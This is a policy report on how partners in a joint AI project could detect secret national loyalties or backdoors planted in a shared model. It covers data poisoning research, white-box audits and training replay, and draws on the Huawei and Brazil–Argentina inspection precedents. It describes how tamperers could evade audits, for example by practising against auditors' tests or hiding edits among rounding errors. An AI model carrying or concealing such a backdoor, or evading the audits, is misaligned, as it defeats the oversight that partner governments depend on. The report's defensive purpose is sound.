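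Auditors might not recognise poisoned training data when they read it. Conversations that encourage political violence would alarm any reader, but examples that teach a model to treat one country's survey data as more reliable look like ordinary analysis. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned data can pass every screen they tried and still corrupt the model, though the traits it planted were fairly simple, such as a fondness for the United Kingdom. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* leaves open whether a strategic loyalty could get through in the same way, but argues that instilling one would probably take much more data, which would give screeners more chances to catch it.

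Clarke and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can make poisoned data more effective, so partners cannot rely on their own clean contributions to dilute any poison.

There is less evidence on what partners would gain from reading the code. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of April 2026* (2026) summarises an experiment with 11 sabotaged codebases for AI research. The best AI auditor rated a random sabotaged codebase as more suspicious than a random clean one about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People working with AI assistance did slightly worse. An inspector who read the code correctly would still have to establish that the project had used it.

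### Examining the weights

White-box tools helped little in the AuditBench experiments. They raised the investigator's success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models and lowered it slightly on the versions with the strongest training against confession. White-box access ought to help most, since a loyalty has to exist somewhere in the weights even when the model isn't acting on it, but the investigator often failed to draw the right conclusion from relevant evidence the tools produced.

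Other results from 2026 are more encouraging. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a publicly available model, which they assume to be clean, to reproduce the suspect model's internal computations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, the public model learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour.

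The auditors then give both models a wide range of new prompts. Each layer of a model turns a prompt into a long list of numbers, and the auditors add up the differences between the two models' lists over all the layers. The total is small on ordinary prompts. An unusually large total means that the suspect model is doing something the clean model never learned.

The researchers tried this on eight models with backdoors. In all eight, prompts that contained the trigger stood out by at least seven standard deviations on their preferred measure. An inspector wouldn't have those prompts, but related ones often stood out too. One model produced a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that only concerned Harry Potter scored six standard deviations above normal, and prompts from people obsessed with other fictional worlds scored 2.7. A partner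 might similarly see that questions about disputed gas fields stand out, and know to investigate that topic, without finding the exact wording that triggers the loyalty.

When the researchers trained the Harry Potter model to evade the test, its backdoor worked less than half the time, but they made only one such attempt. The method is little help with arbitrary passwords, which have no related prompts. It also can't find behaviour triggered by common prompts, because the clean model would learn that behaviour along with everything else. It could therefore miss a broad loyalty that affects everyday work. Haselhorst and colleagues placed a few of the test prompts close to the triggers by hand, and they tested only models with 7 to 9 billion weights, far smaller than anything a joint project would build.

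Two other methods did well on similarly modest models. Microsoft's "Trigger in the Haystack" scanner tries to extract poisoned examples that a model has memorised and work out the trigger from them. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it flagged 36 of 41 poisoned models and none of 13 clean ones, but may miss triggers that depend on context. The method in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) worked on all seven AuditBench models that passed a preliminary check. Six others failed the check, which required the hidden behaviour to appear in more than half of the answers to prompts designed to provoke it. Inspectors looking for a few slanted summaries a month would have much less evidence to work with.

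*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) describes something closer to national loyalties, though nobody had planted them. The researchers compared the internals of pairs of models from different developers and looked for patterns that only one model contained. In Alibaba's Qwen they found a pattern for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but it produced propaganda when the researchers strengthened the pattern and answered more truthfully when they weakened it. In Meta's Llama they found a pattern for American exceptionalism, though in only four of five runs.

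This kind of result is the most useful to an ally because it identifies a national bias in a model that nobody prepared for the experiment. But Jiralerspong and Bricken treat the method as a first screen, because most of the differences it flags are unimportant. The method also requires a comparable model from another developer.

White-box evidence also doesn't establish whether a bias is deliberate. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about whether anyone trained the patterns in on purpose. Haselhorst and colleagues found modest signs of political censorship in two Chinese models but also make no claim about intent, because their method can't distinguish deliberate training from a side effect.

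Training records can help settle that question. Forethought recommends that developers keep an unalterable log of all training data, so that auditors can search it for the cause of whatever they find in the model. Davidson expects audits without such records to be insufficient eventually. A partner would still need a replay of the training to confirm that the logged data produced the weights.

Davidson also argues that attackers gain a strong advantage if they can practise against the auditors' methods, and suggests that developers keep some details of their audits secret. Partners in a joint project would find this difficult, because if they ran their tests on the project's servers, the leading member's engineers could record every question and adjust the next version until it passed. A partner with its own copy of the weights could test in private, which may be a better reason to want a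 copy than any single white-box method published so far.

### Who makes the auditing tools

AI models did much of the work in these experiments, including screening data, questioning suspect models, judging answers and writing test prompts. Partners would need AI for the same jobs. But the most capable AI a partner can use may well be the shared model, or a tool the project built with it, in which case the auditor could be disloyal too.

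Partners could avoid this by using tools from other developers. In *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, Kwon and colleagues advise governments to obtain their evaluation tools independently of the systems they evaluate. The experiments suggest that this is practical, because an auditing model doesn't need to share a developer or a design with the model under audit. The AI investigator in AuditBench came from Anthropic, and the models it examined came from Meta. Lamerton and Roger used one of Anthropic's models to screen the data for models based on Alibaba's Qwen.

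An audit needs to come from someone the suspected government doesn't control, which counts against using a second American company to look for a loyalty to Washington. A Chinese company would have no motive to overlook such a loyalty, although it might be tempted to invent one. Inventing a loyalty is less dangerous than overlooking one, because partners can check an accusation. Their own staff can rerun the prompts or read the training documents it relies on. They have no comparable way to check a report that found nothing.

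Partners can still test the tools before relying on them. A partner could plant a loyalty to the leading member in one small model of its own and a loyalty to some other country in another, then see which ones each tool finds. If a tool reliably caught loyalty to Russia but kept missing loyalty to the United States, the partner would have good reason to look for another supplier.

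## Can a partner train its own copy?

Auditors who examine a finished model depend on the leading member to supply the model, the training records or both. A partner could reduce this dependence by doing some of the training itself. "Training its own copy" could mean three things, which guard against different kinds of tampering.

In a full replay, the partner repeats the project's whole training run from the initial weights. Developers routinely save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, so the partner could instead replay only some of the segments between checkpoints. It would start each segment from the checkpoint at the beginning and see whether training produces the checkpoint at the end. In independent retraining, the partner trains a separate model and does not expect to get the same weights.

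| Method | What the partner could find | What it would miss | Cost if the project's run cost $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full replay | Undeclared data, edited or swapped weights | Poison in the declared data | About $1 billion |
| Replay of 100 segments in 1,000 | The same, if it happened in those 100 | Poison in the declared data, and anything in the other 900 | About $100 million |
| Independent retraining | Effects of poison in data or code that the partner replaced | Poison in anything both models share | $1 billion or more |

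The costs assume that repeating a training step costs as much as running it the first time.

Since replay can't expose poison in the declared data, a partner would need to screen that data as well.

### Why the same recipe gives different weights

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round the result of each calculation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding 65,504, −65,504 and 1 in a 16-bit format common in AI. Adding the two large numbers first gives 0, and adding 1 then gives 1. Adding −65,504 and 1 first gives −65,503, which the format cannot store, so the computer rounds it to −65,504. Adding 65,504 then gives 0.

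AI chips split long sums among thousands of small processors, and different chips split them differently. In another *Hawkeye* example, one short calculation gives 0 on one type of NVIDIA chip and 0.0020 on another. Each training step builds on the weights from the step before, so these differences accumulate. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) ran the same training on three types of chip and got three different models, even though they used the same software and random seed, and settings meant to keep the results identical.

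A mismatch therefore doesn't prove tampering. Partners could tolerate small differences, but then the leading member could hide small changes among the rounding errors.

A right to see the data and code would not be enough for a replay either. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, notes that the weights also depend on the training settings, the random numbers drawn during the run, the software versions, and the chips and the connections between them. Even publishing everything on the strictest existing openness checklist would not guarantee that someone else could rebuild the same weights. A treaty would have to list these records, and engineers would have to start keeping them before training begins.

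### What researchers have replayed so far

Early work accepted approximate matches. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, trained a model with 124 million weights and saved 18 checkpoints. When they secretly added 5% of outside data to one segment, replaying that segment gave visibly different weights. They also found a way to choose which segments to replay. A model fits the examples it has just seen unusually well, so a checkpoint that doesn't show this effect on its declared data is suspect. Running this and their other new tests on every segment added about 1.3% to the computation needed for training.

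Choi and colleagues also closed two loopholes that a leading member could exploit. A trainer can pick supposedly random starting weights that suit its purposes, or steer a model by choosing the order of clean training data. They compute both the starting weights and the data order from a fingerprint of the whole dataset. Changing a single character in the dataset changes both, so the trainer can't plan the order in advance.

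But the method misses small edits to the weights and modest amounts of extra data in a few segments, and either could be enough to plant a backdoor. It also does not cover reinforcement learning, a common part of post-training in which the model learns from scores on its own answers, because those answers and scores do not exist when training starts.

Srivastava and colleagues made the match exact a year later. The trainer calculates with more digits than the model needs, rounds regularly, and records which way it rounded in close cases so that the auditor can do the same. This gave identical weights on three types of chip, though only for models with 23 million and 117 million weights. Their procedure for settling disputes could be just as useful to allies. If the final weights differ, the two sides compare fingerprints of the checkpoint halfway through training, then repeat this within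 whichever half contains the first difference, until they have narrowed it to one segment. With 1,000 segments, this would take about ten comparisons. A third country could then rerun that segment and decide who was right, which would be much easier than judging between two experts on whether a summary was slanted.

By September 2026, researchers had trained a complete language model that others could reproduce exactly. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 400 billion word fragments, using 48 NVIDIA H100 chips for about four weeks. They published all the data, a checkpoint for every 100 training steps and a fingerprint for every step. Anyone can replay any of the 80,957 steps on an NVIDIA chip, an ordinary processor or a recent Apple computer and get exactly the same result, because the software fixes the order of every sum. An auditor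 could therefore detect a backdoor planted with undeclared data.

Training took about five times as long as it would have with standard software. At that rate, a $1 billion run would cost roughly $5 billion, even if no partner replayed any of it.

A joint project could probably avoid most of that overhead if everyone used the same type of chip. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes training software that repeats its calculations exactly with little loss of speed. DeepSeek built it to find faults in its own training and does not claim that the results would match on other hardware. For disputes between different machines, Badash and colleagues worked out how NVIDIA's chips order and round their sums, and reproduced this behavior exactly on an ordinary processor. The trainer doesn't have to change anything, and the auditor needs to know only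 which chip the trainer used. However, the method covers only matrix multiplication, the main operation in training, and would be better suited to settling a dispute about one step than to replaying thousands.

Fine-tuning takes fewer steps, and it is where the leading member is most likely to interfere. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) replayed 2,100 fine-tuning steps bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, though the fine-tuning changed only a small add-on to each model.

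Reinforcement learning may also become checkable. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that an inspector can reproduce a model's answers exactly, without slowing the model down, if the operator records the type of chip, the exact weights and how it divided the work among the chips, and if the software avoids one class of operations whose order varies. In principle, partners could use this to confirm that the model produced the answers it was then trained on, and then replay the training on those answers.

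### How many segments should partners replay?

Suppose the leading member has tampered with 10 of 1,000 segments and the partners replay 100 at random. The chance that they miss the first tampered segment is 900 in 1,000. If they miss it, the chance that they also miss the second is 899 in 999, and so on down to 891 in 991 for the tenth. Multiplying these gives a 35% chance of missing all ten, so the partners have about a 65% chance of catching at least one. Replaying 300 segments raises that to about 97%.

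The leading member can choose to tamper with only one segment, in which case the partners have just a 10% chance of finding it by replaying 100 segments and a 30% chance by replaying 300. One segment could easily hold the 250 malicious documents that were enough to create a backdoor in the experiment Banerjee and Aarne cite. Random checks are therefore likely to miss a small secret addition to the training data, though they are good at catching a large one.

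Loyalties planted late in training are the most likely to survive, so partners would do better to replay the last stretch of pre-training and all of post-training, which usually takes less computing than pre-training. They would replay only samples of the earlier training.

Choosing segments that look odd is less reliable. Xia and colleagues ranked steps by sudden changes in the model's errors and weights, and checked the most unusual ones more heavily. Compared with random sampling, this cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests where the trainer had changed the size of the learning steps. When the trainer had skipped steps instead, the audit took 38% longer because the skipped steps looked ordinary. The researchers also knew what the tampering was when they set the number of checks, which partners wouldn't know.

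The leading member must commit to its training records before it learns which segments its partners will replay. Otherwise it could remove evidence of tampering from those segments. In the *ReplayAudit* design, the trainer first hands over fingerprints of all its records so that it can't alter them later. The auditor then draws the sample using random numbers published after the handover.

### What would the checks cost?

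*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* projected that a leading training run would cost $1.1 billion in 2026, $2.8 billion in 2027 and $6.6 billion in 2028. It started from an estimate of $480 million for xAI's Grok 4 and multiplied by 2.4 each year, a method it warns is unreliable. The 2026 figure may be somewhat high. The most expensive run as of July 2026 had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, adjusted for inflation, according to estimates from the research group Epoch AI that Poleg charts in *The price of the frontier*.

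If a training run cost $1 billion, replaying 300 of its 1,000 segments would cost about $300 million, or $37.5 million for each of the leading member's eight partners in the draft treaty. Anthropic spent about that $300 million every three days on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, when its total was nearly $10 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Forethought imagines that the joint project's run might be ten times larger, which would raise each partner's share to $375 million. A country like Germany or Japan could afford that with difficulty, but New Zealand would probably have to rely on the others.

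Choi and colleagues dismissed full replay as a routine tool for regulators, because a government that checked every developer would need as much computing as all of them combined. But partners in a joint project would have only one developer to check.

Partners would still need enough chips to replay the segments. If the original run used 200,000 chips for 90 days, replaying 100 segments would take Jupiter, a German public supercomputer with 24,000 chips, about 75 days, assuming its chips were equally fast and of the right type. Replaying 300 would take more than seven months. But each segment starts from its own checkpoint, so Japan could replay some while Germany replayed others, without a fast connection between them.

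A partner that wanted to retrain the model independently could not divide the work so easily, and it would have to pay for more than the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about 10% of this went on the final runs for the models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. A partner with the project's recipe could avoid most of this spending, but it would have to check every part of the recipe that it reused.

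### How to compare two different models

A partner that trained its own model would have to compare how it and the shared model behave or how they work inside. Comparing the weights would not be enough, because two models that start from different random numbers can end up with completely different weights and still behave much alike.

For instance, the partner could give both models the same 1,000 questions about disputes between the leading member and other countries. Suppose the shared model sides with the leading member in 56% of its answers and the partner's own model does so in 50%. With 1,000 questions, chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. But two clean models would also differ somewhat, because they learned from different pages or in a different order. If clean models typically differ by five points, a gap of six is poor evidence of tampering. The partner could train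 several small models on clean data to measure the normal spread, although the spread might be different for larger models. The test would also miss a loyalty that appears only in response to a trigger the questions didn't contain.

The partner could also compare the models' internals with the method Jiralerspong and Bricken used to find patterns of Chinese and American bias. They feed both models the same text, and software builds a dictionary of about 131,000 patterns from which it can reconstruct what happens inside each model. Both models share some of the patterns, and each has a small set reserved for it. Anything that only one model does should end up in its reserved set, where an auditor can look for it.

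In tests on artificial data with known answers, the newer version of the comparison method found more of the real differences than older versions did, but it usually raised more false alarms. Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama differ in many ways that have nothing to do with tampering. A partner that reused most of the project's data and code should have fewer differences to sort through. But any poison in the reused material would affect both models, so the comparison would not reveal it. Replacing more of the material can avoid more of the poison, but it also makes the comparison harder.

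The partner could instead redo only the post-training, at a fraction of the cost of a new model. It would take the project's base model, ideally after replaying part of its training, and fine-tune it on examples written by its own experts. This would avoid any loyalty planted in the project's fine-tuning data, but the partner would still inherit whatever was in the base model. Good examples are also expensive; the *Blueprint* describes expert-labelled data as the costliest and hardest to obtain.

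Some partners may not have to train anything. Several companies publish the weights of capable models, and a ministry could use three of these models, from different countries, to summarise the same reports as the shared model. This is a version of Banerjee's proposal to have models from different companies check each other. As a way to spot slanted summaries, it would be much better value than a $1 billion copy.

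### Could the partners build a model without the United States?

An independent copy would be even more useful if the partners could run it as their main model. The *Blueprint*, a memo by 29 researchers and policy experts published in November 2025, argues that mid-sized powers should jointly build their own frontier models. If they adopt American or Chinese systems, the suppliers can take their data, cut off service or build in their own values. If they hold back, they fall behind economically and militarily. No mid-sized country can afford to stay at the frontier alone, but sharing the cost of training a model makes sense because that cost doesn't depend on how many people use it.

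The memo also argues that these countries have more resources than their computing power suggests. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Most training data is public. DeepSeek and the French company Mistral came close to the frontier with less money, which suggests that a partnership wouldn't have to match American spending.

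Computing power is the main obstacle for a partner that wants to train its own copy. The *Blueprint* puts the United States' share of the world's AI computing power at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. By its count, in October 2025 the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100 chips, and the other G7 countries together had 79,000. Competing has since become more expensive. The memo expected American companies to spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, while Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts the biggest American technology companies' spending on computing clusters in 2026 at about $670 billion.

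In *Pooling Europe's compute*, a report for RAND, Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026) estimate that Europe had about 123,000 H100-equivalents in operation at the start of 2026, against roughly 1.4 million in the United States. Counting confirmed and likely projects, they expect 3.2 million in Europe and at least 19.4 million in the United States by 2030. Europe would go from about an eleventh of American capacity to about a sixth. All of Europe's chips at the start of 2026 would have needed nearly five months to replay the 90-day run imagined above.

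Many of those chips are in clusters too small for frontier training. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele see a partial solution in distributed training, which adds no chips but lets data centres in different places work on one model. In a common version, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, then the sites average their changes and continue from the result. The sites exchange far less data than chips in a single building would. Smaller sites are also easier to connect to the electricity grid, which matters because the largest runs already needed well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households, when *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) appeared. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele add that more countries could host a data centre, which should make the politics easier.

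Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, who both contributed to the *Blueprint*'s plan, support it in *Access is Not Safety* but say that nobody has demonstrated the newer methods at the scale of the largest models. One public attempt in June 2026 trained a model with 8 billion weights across thousands of assorted chips, according to Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026).

More computing power might not be enough. The EU plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 H100-equivalents each, but the think tank interface criticises the plan for assuming that a lack of computing power is Europe's main obstacle. The *Blueprint* concedes that the chips would mostly come from American companies. Renting chips abroad would be riskier still. In January 2026 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would let the government license remote access to American technology,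 according to The Future Society's *What compute on European soil might buy Europe* (2026). The *Blueprint* also warns that a foreign data centre could manipulate a model's behaviour. A partner that retrained its copy in a rented American data centre to check for American tampering would therefore gain little independence.

Building a model may not even be the best use of the money. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, argue that this depends on how fast AI advances and how far the best models stay ahead of cheap alternatives. If progress is fast and the gap is large, some countries may do better to control something the leading AI companies can't do without, such as a key part of the chip supply chain, and use it to secure access. They consider such leverage valuable in almost every scenario. Countries also have less reason to pay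 for a new model if open models stay close behind the best ones. The *Blueprint* objects that licences for open models can forbid military use, and that security agencies may stop companies from releasing the most capable ones.

These objections are strongest against a plan to catch up with the United States. Partners need much less to check a shared model. A few tens of thousands of chips of the right type would let them replay post-training and a good sample of the rest of training, and a model somewhat behind the frontier could still serve for comparison and as an emergency replacement. So even governments that doubt they could ever build a leading model have a reason to own some computing power.

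A Dutch ministry using a model built without the United States would not have to worry about American tampering, but it might still have to worry about French or German tampering. The *Blueprint* proposes a few core facilities, and the countries that host them would have the best chance to tamper. Distributed training would give every site a chance, since any of them could train on poisoned data and pass the effects to the others in the next round of averaging. The other sites would have to replay that site's work to detect this. Methods that let sites train without waiting for one another would make detection harder, because the partners would also need a record of the order in which each site's changes arrived.

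## Britain's inspection of Huawei's source code

In 2010 a team of security-cleared engineers in Oxfordshire began inspecting products from the Chinese company Huawei, a major supplier to British phone and broadband networks. Their work may have let Britain scrutinise Huawei more closely than any other supplier, according to *The UK's New Way on Huawei*, a commentary from RUSI, a London defence think tank. Because Huawei came from a rival state, British officials had good reason to inspect it thoroughly and did not have to worry about damaging a friendship. The case therefore shows what inspectors can find, but not whether allies would inspect one another as thoroughly.

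### Who ran the centre

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury in November 2010 under an agreement between the company and the British government. Huawei owned and funded it. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, directed its work and sponsored its staff's security clearances. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018*, staff needed the same level of clearance as members of the intelligence services, and three recruits who failed the vetting in 2017 had to leave. The centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018 and completed 39 product evaluations that year.

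Huawei was supposed to deliver source code within 30 days of the inspectors' request and hardware within 12 weeks. The inspectors also built replicas of the operators' networks to test the equipment in realistic conditions. British officials could visit Huawei's offices in China. In Shanghai in June 2018, the NCSC picked a common encryption component, OpenSSL, and had queries about it run on Huawei's live development database. The results showed that Huawei allowed its products to use an unmanageable number of versions of OpenSSL, some with known security flaws, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019*. Partners in a joint AI project could ask for a similar right to name a dataset without warning and watch the engineers look it up in the training logs.

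From 2014 an Oversight Board supervised the centre. The head of the NCSC chaired it, a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came mostly from government departments and telecoms operators. The Board worked by consensus, but GCHQ could settle any disagreement. It reported every year to the National Security Adviser, who passed copies to the National Security Council and Parliament's intelligence committee. All its reports from 2018 to 2021 were unanimous, so the Huawei executives on the Board endorsed harsh criticism of their own company. A joint project could copy this arrangement by giving the leading member a seat on the inspecting body but not the power to settle disagreements.

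The government also paid the accountants Ernst & Young to check each year that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering with the centre. They found only minor lapses. In 2019, for example, three reports on low-impact flaws reached Huawei before the centre had formally sent them to the NCSC or the operators. But the centre depended on the company it inspected. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* records that Huawei was late in renewing the letter authorising the centre's director to manage its money and staff, and that a contractual matter had limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products to inspect.

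The public has seen no report since then. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* reports, citing the Telegraph, that the culture secretary at the time decided against publication.

### Was it the same software?

Programmers write source code, which other programmers can read. A program called a compiler translates it into a binary, the machine instructions that the equipment runs. The inspectors in Banbury read source code, but British networks ran binaries that Huawei had compiled in China. If Huawei had compiled them from different code, the inspectors could have read every line they received without learning what the networks were running.

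To rule this out, the inspectors had to compile the code themselves, using the same tools and settings as Huawei, and compare the result with the binary that Huawei shipped. The two could differ, since a compiler may insert the time of day, for instance, but the inspectors had to be able to explain every difference. The Board called this test binary equivalence.

The centre first tried it in 2011 and failed, because Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the code for features that British operators had bought. Huawei agreed in December 2016 to provide all the code and did so during 2017, so the inspectors had been reading incomplete code for about six years. During that time, the HCSEC Oversight Board wrote in its *2016 Annual Report* that it was content to advise the government that any risks had been sufficiently mitigated.

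Even with all the code, the inspectors often could not reproduce the binaries, because Huawei's own build process was not repeatable. Its build computers contained leftovers from earlier builds, and some of its tools could turn the same code into different binaries. By mid-2018 the inspectors could rebuild one product, but British operators could not install that version because it required other software versions that their networks didn't have. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* gives a total of eight matching builds by the end of 2019, eight years after the first attempt. The NCSC doubted that the progress would last, because Huawei was achieving the matches through a special project for Britain rather than through its normal software development.

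Huawei also supplied different versions of the same product to different customers. In 2019 the centre had to analyse five versions of one 5G base station for four operators.

### Fingerprints for weights

Partners in a joint AI project would find the matching much easier. The weights are a file of numbers, and a ministry's computers can load the same file that the inspectors examined, without compiling it first. The partners only have to confirm that the file is the same, which they can do by comparing fingerprints. A standard method, SHA-256, produces a fingerprint of 256 ones and zeros from a file of any size.

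A leading member that wanted to cheat would need a clean file and a doctored one with the same fingerprint. Finding such a pair by trial and error would require about 2^128 (3 × 10^38) attempts. At a billion billion attempts per second, the search would take roughly ten trillion years.

Partners would have to compute the fingerprint themselves, on the machines that run the model. If the model ran in the leading member's data centre and partners relied on that government to report the fingerprint, it could report the approved one while running a different model. A partner with its own copy of the approved weights could still detect this by trying to reproduce a sample of the model's recorded answers, provided the project kept the records needed for an exact match.

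Engineers also often compress a model's weights so that it needs less computing power, which creates a new file with a new fingerprint. The partners would have to repeat the compression and compare the results, as the Banbury inspectors tried to do with Huawei's builds. They would also need fingerprints for the model's filters and standing instructions. If each ministry had its own fine-tuned version, every version would need a separate inspection, as the five base stations did.

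Understanding the approved file is much harder than checking that a copy matches it. An inspector in Banbury could read a line of code and work out what it did, but a single weight, such as 0.0173, can't be interpreted by itself because a model's behaviour depends on billions of weights acting together. The closest equivalents of Huawei's source code are the training data and the training program, and partners would need a replay of the training to confirm that these produced the weights.

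### What the inspectors found

The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to British operators in 2018 and significantly more in 2019. Many were basic, such as default passwords, weak encryption and errors that could let an outsider crash the equipment. One version of the software for a 4G base station contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, in four different versions. A later release had six complete copies but still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006.

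From 2018 to 2020 the Board told the government that it could give only limited assurance that Britain could manage the long-term risks. One reason was that nobody could trace most of the running software back to the code the inspectors had read. The other was that Huawei's engineering was so disorderly that a fix to one product might never reach another, and products the centre had not yet examined probably had flaws too. The Board could give even limited assurance only because the inspectors by then knew the existing defects fairly well.

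Finding the problems did not ensure that Huawei would fix them. In 2016 the centre described many of the faults in the build process, and Huawei rejected its findings. Two years later, the NCSC concluded that the same faults existed throughout Huawei's product lines. Huawei then promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering, but the NCSC never saw a plan it considered credible. In 2020 Huawei repaired every vulnerability the centre reported, but the Board saw no overall improvement in Huawei's software quality.

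The centre normally sent its findings to Huawei, the NCSC and the affected operators at the same time. In rare cases, the centre could delay giving Huawei the full details of a nationally significant flaw until Britain had assessed the danger and protected itself, and it did so in 2019. Partners in a joint project would need the same option, because a leading member that learned which trigger they had found could remove it and plant another.

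### Careless or deliberate?

The inspectors found one defect that looked much more suspicious than a forgotten password. Lines outside the main program redefined a safe function for copying data into memory as a common but unsafe one. The unsafe function doesn't check whether the data will fit, so any excess overwrites whatever is stored next to it, which an attacker can exploit to take control of the machine. The safe function checks the size first, and Huawei's rules required programmers to use it. Anyone reviewing the main program would see the safe function's name, but the compiler would use the unsafe version.

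The HCSEC Oversight Board concluded that some developers might be "actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it". Hiding bad work from a manager is deliberate, but it is different from giving Chinese intelligence access. In its 2019 and 2020 reports, the Board recorded the NCSC's belief that the defects did not result from Chinese state interference, but it did not publish the evidence for that belief.

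Another incident was just as ambiguous. In 2019 the NCSC told Huawei to repair critical flaws in broadband equipment, and the repair introduced a command that switched off the product's extra layers of protection. Such a command might have been useful to a spy, but the NCSC blamed it on Huawei's poor repair process.

The Board did not say that Huawei's equipment was free of backdoors, although Huawei (2019) presented the Board's findings as confirmation of this. The NCSC's judgement covered only the defects the inspectors had found. The centre had no basis for ruling out others, because it couldn't match most of the code to the running product.

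Partners who found a bias in a shared model would have the same difficulty. One approach is to check whom the errors help. If a model made 20 independent mistakes about disputes between two countries, and each was equally likely to favour either side, the chance that all 20 would favour the leading member is about one in a million. But an unintended bias in the training text could also make all 20 favour the same side, so a one-sided result would justify an investigation but could not prove tampering.

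Good records would help more. The NCSC expected Huawei to be able to trace every binary to the code and programmers that produced it, but Huawei's records were so poor that the NCSC had little confidence the company could find the true cause of a fault. In a joint project, members could require the leading member to log who added and who approved each batch of training data, and treat any gap in the log as a breach. They would not have to prove why an entry was missing, so a government would gain less from keeping poor records to hide tampering.

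Britain could demand repairs without proving that a flaw was deliberate, since the flaw was dangerous either way. Partners could likewise agree to suspend any model with an unexplained bias until the project had corrected it. But if they also wanted to punish tampering, they would need evidence of intent.

### The ban

In January 2020 the British government decided that Huawei could stay in 5G networks, but only outside their most sensitive parts and with a share of at most 35%. The NCSC (2020) treated the company as high risk because a 2017 Chinese law could compel it to act against Britain, the Chinese state carried out cyber attacks on Britain, and Huawei already had a large market share. The NCSC also cited Huawei's poor engineering, which it knew about largely from the inspections. Even a perfect inspection report would not have removed the concern about Chinese law, because Beijing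 could order Huawei to tamper with a later update.

Six months later, the government banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and told them to remove what they had by 2027. The Board had no input into this decision. By then the defects had been public for two years, and the government had known about them when it set the 35% limit. It changed its policy after the United States tightened sanctions in May 2020 to stop Huawei from using American technology to make its chips.

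In its analysis of the sanctions, the NCSC warned that Huawei would have to redesign its products with unfamiliar components or untested tools, and that inspectors might never gain confidence in the results. Huawei's record of poor engineering made a safe redesign seem even less likely, so the centre's findings contributed indirectly to the ban. Meyer (2020), in *The U.K. is finally banning Huawei's 5G equipment*, emphasises politics, describing the ban as a concession to pressure from the United States and many Conservative members of Parliament. Both explanations may be true, since the American sanctions created the technical problem and added to the pressure.

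Acting was expensive because Britain already depended on Huawei's equipment. *UK 5G network faces three-year delay and £2bn extra cost* (Johnston, 2020) reported that the decision would cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by as much as three years. The NCSC advised against removing Huawei from all networks, because replacing so much equipment quickly would be more dangerous than keeping it. It also wanted to allow new Huawei fibre equipment for a transitional period, since only one other established supplier was available. The UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* announced in 2022 that legal orders had been sent to 35 operators. The deadline for removing Huawei from 5G networks was the end of 2027, more than nine years after the Board first reported that it could give only limited assurance.

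The American sanctions also affected the inspectors, because the centre was part of Huawei's British subsidiary and so was on the sanctions list. The listing had already delayed some of its testing tools, and the new rules could have stopped Huawei from sending it products and binaries at all. In November 2020 Huawei moved the centre into a separate company so that it could keep working. Partners who used American chips and software to check a shared AI model would also be exposed to American export rules, and the United States could be the government they suspected of tampering.

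## Nuclear inspections between Brazil and Argentina

For more than thirty years, Argentine inspectors have checked Brazil's nuclear plants and Brazilian inspectors have checked Argentina's, so that each government can be confident the other is not diverting material to a bomb. The Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), which the two countries created in July 1991, organises the inspections. Unlike Britain's one-way inspection of Huawei's products, this arrangement is mutual, and it is the closest existing model for the inspections that members of a joint AI project would need.

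### How the two countries inspect each other

The two countries share control of the agency equally. According to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), each country appoints two of the four members of its governing commission and six of the twelve members of its secretariat, and the two most senior officials swap jobs every year. Each government nominates inspectors who work in its own nuclear industry, and ABACC calls them up for missions in the other country rather than employing them permanently. In 2024, 53 Brazilian and 47 Argentine inspectors were available, and ABACC used 55 of them.

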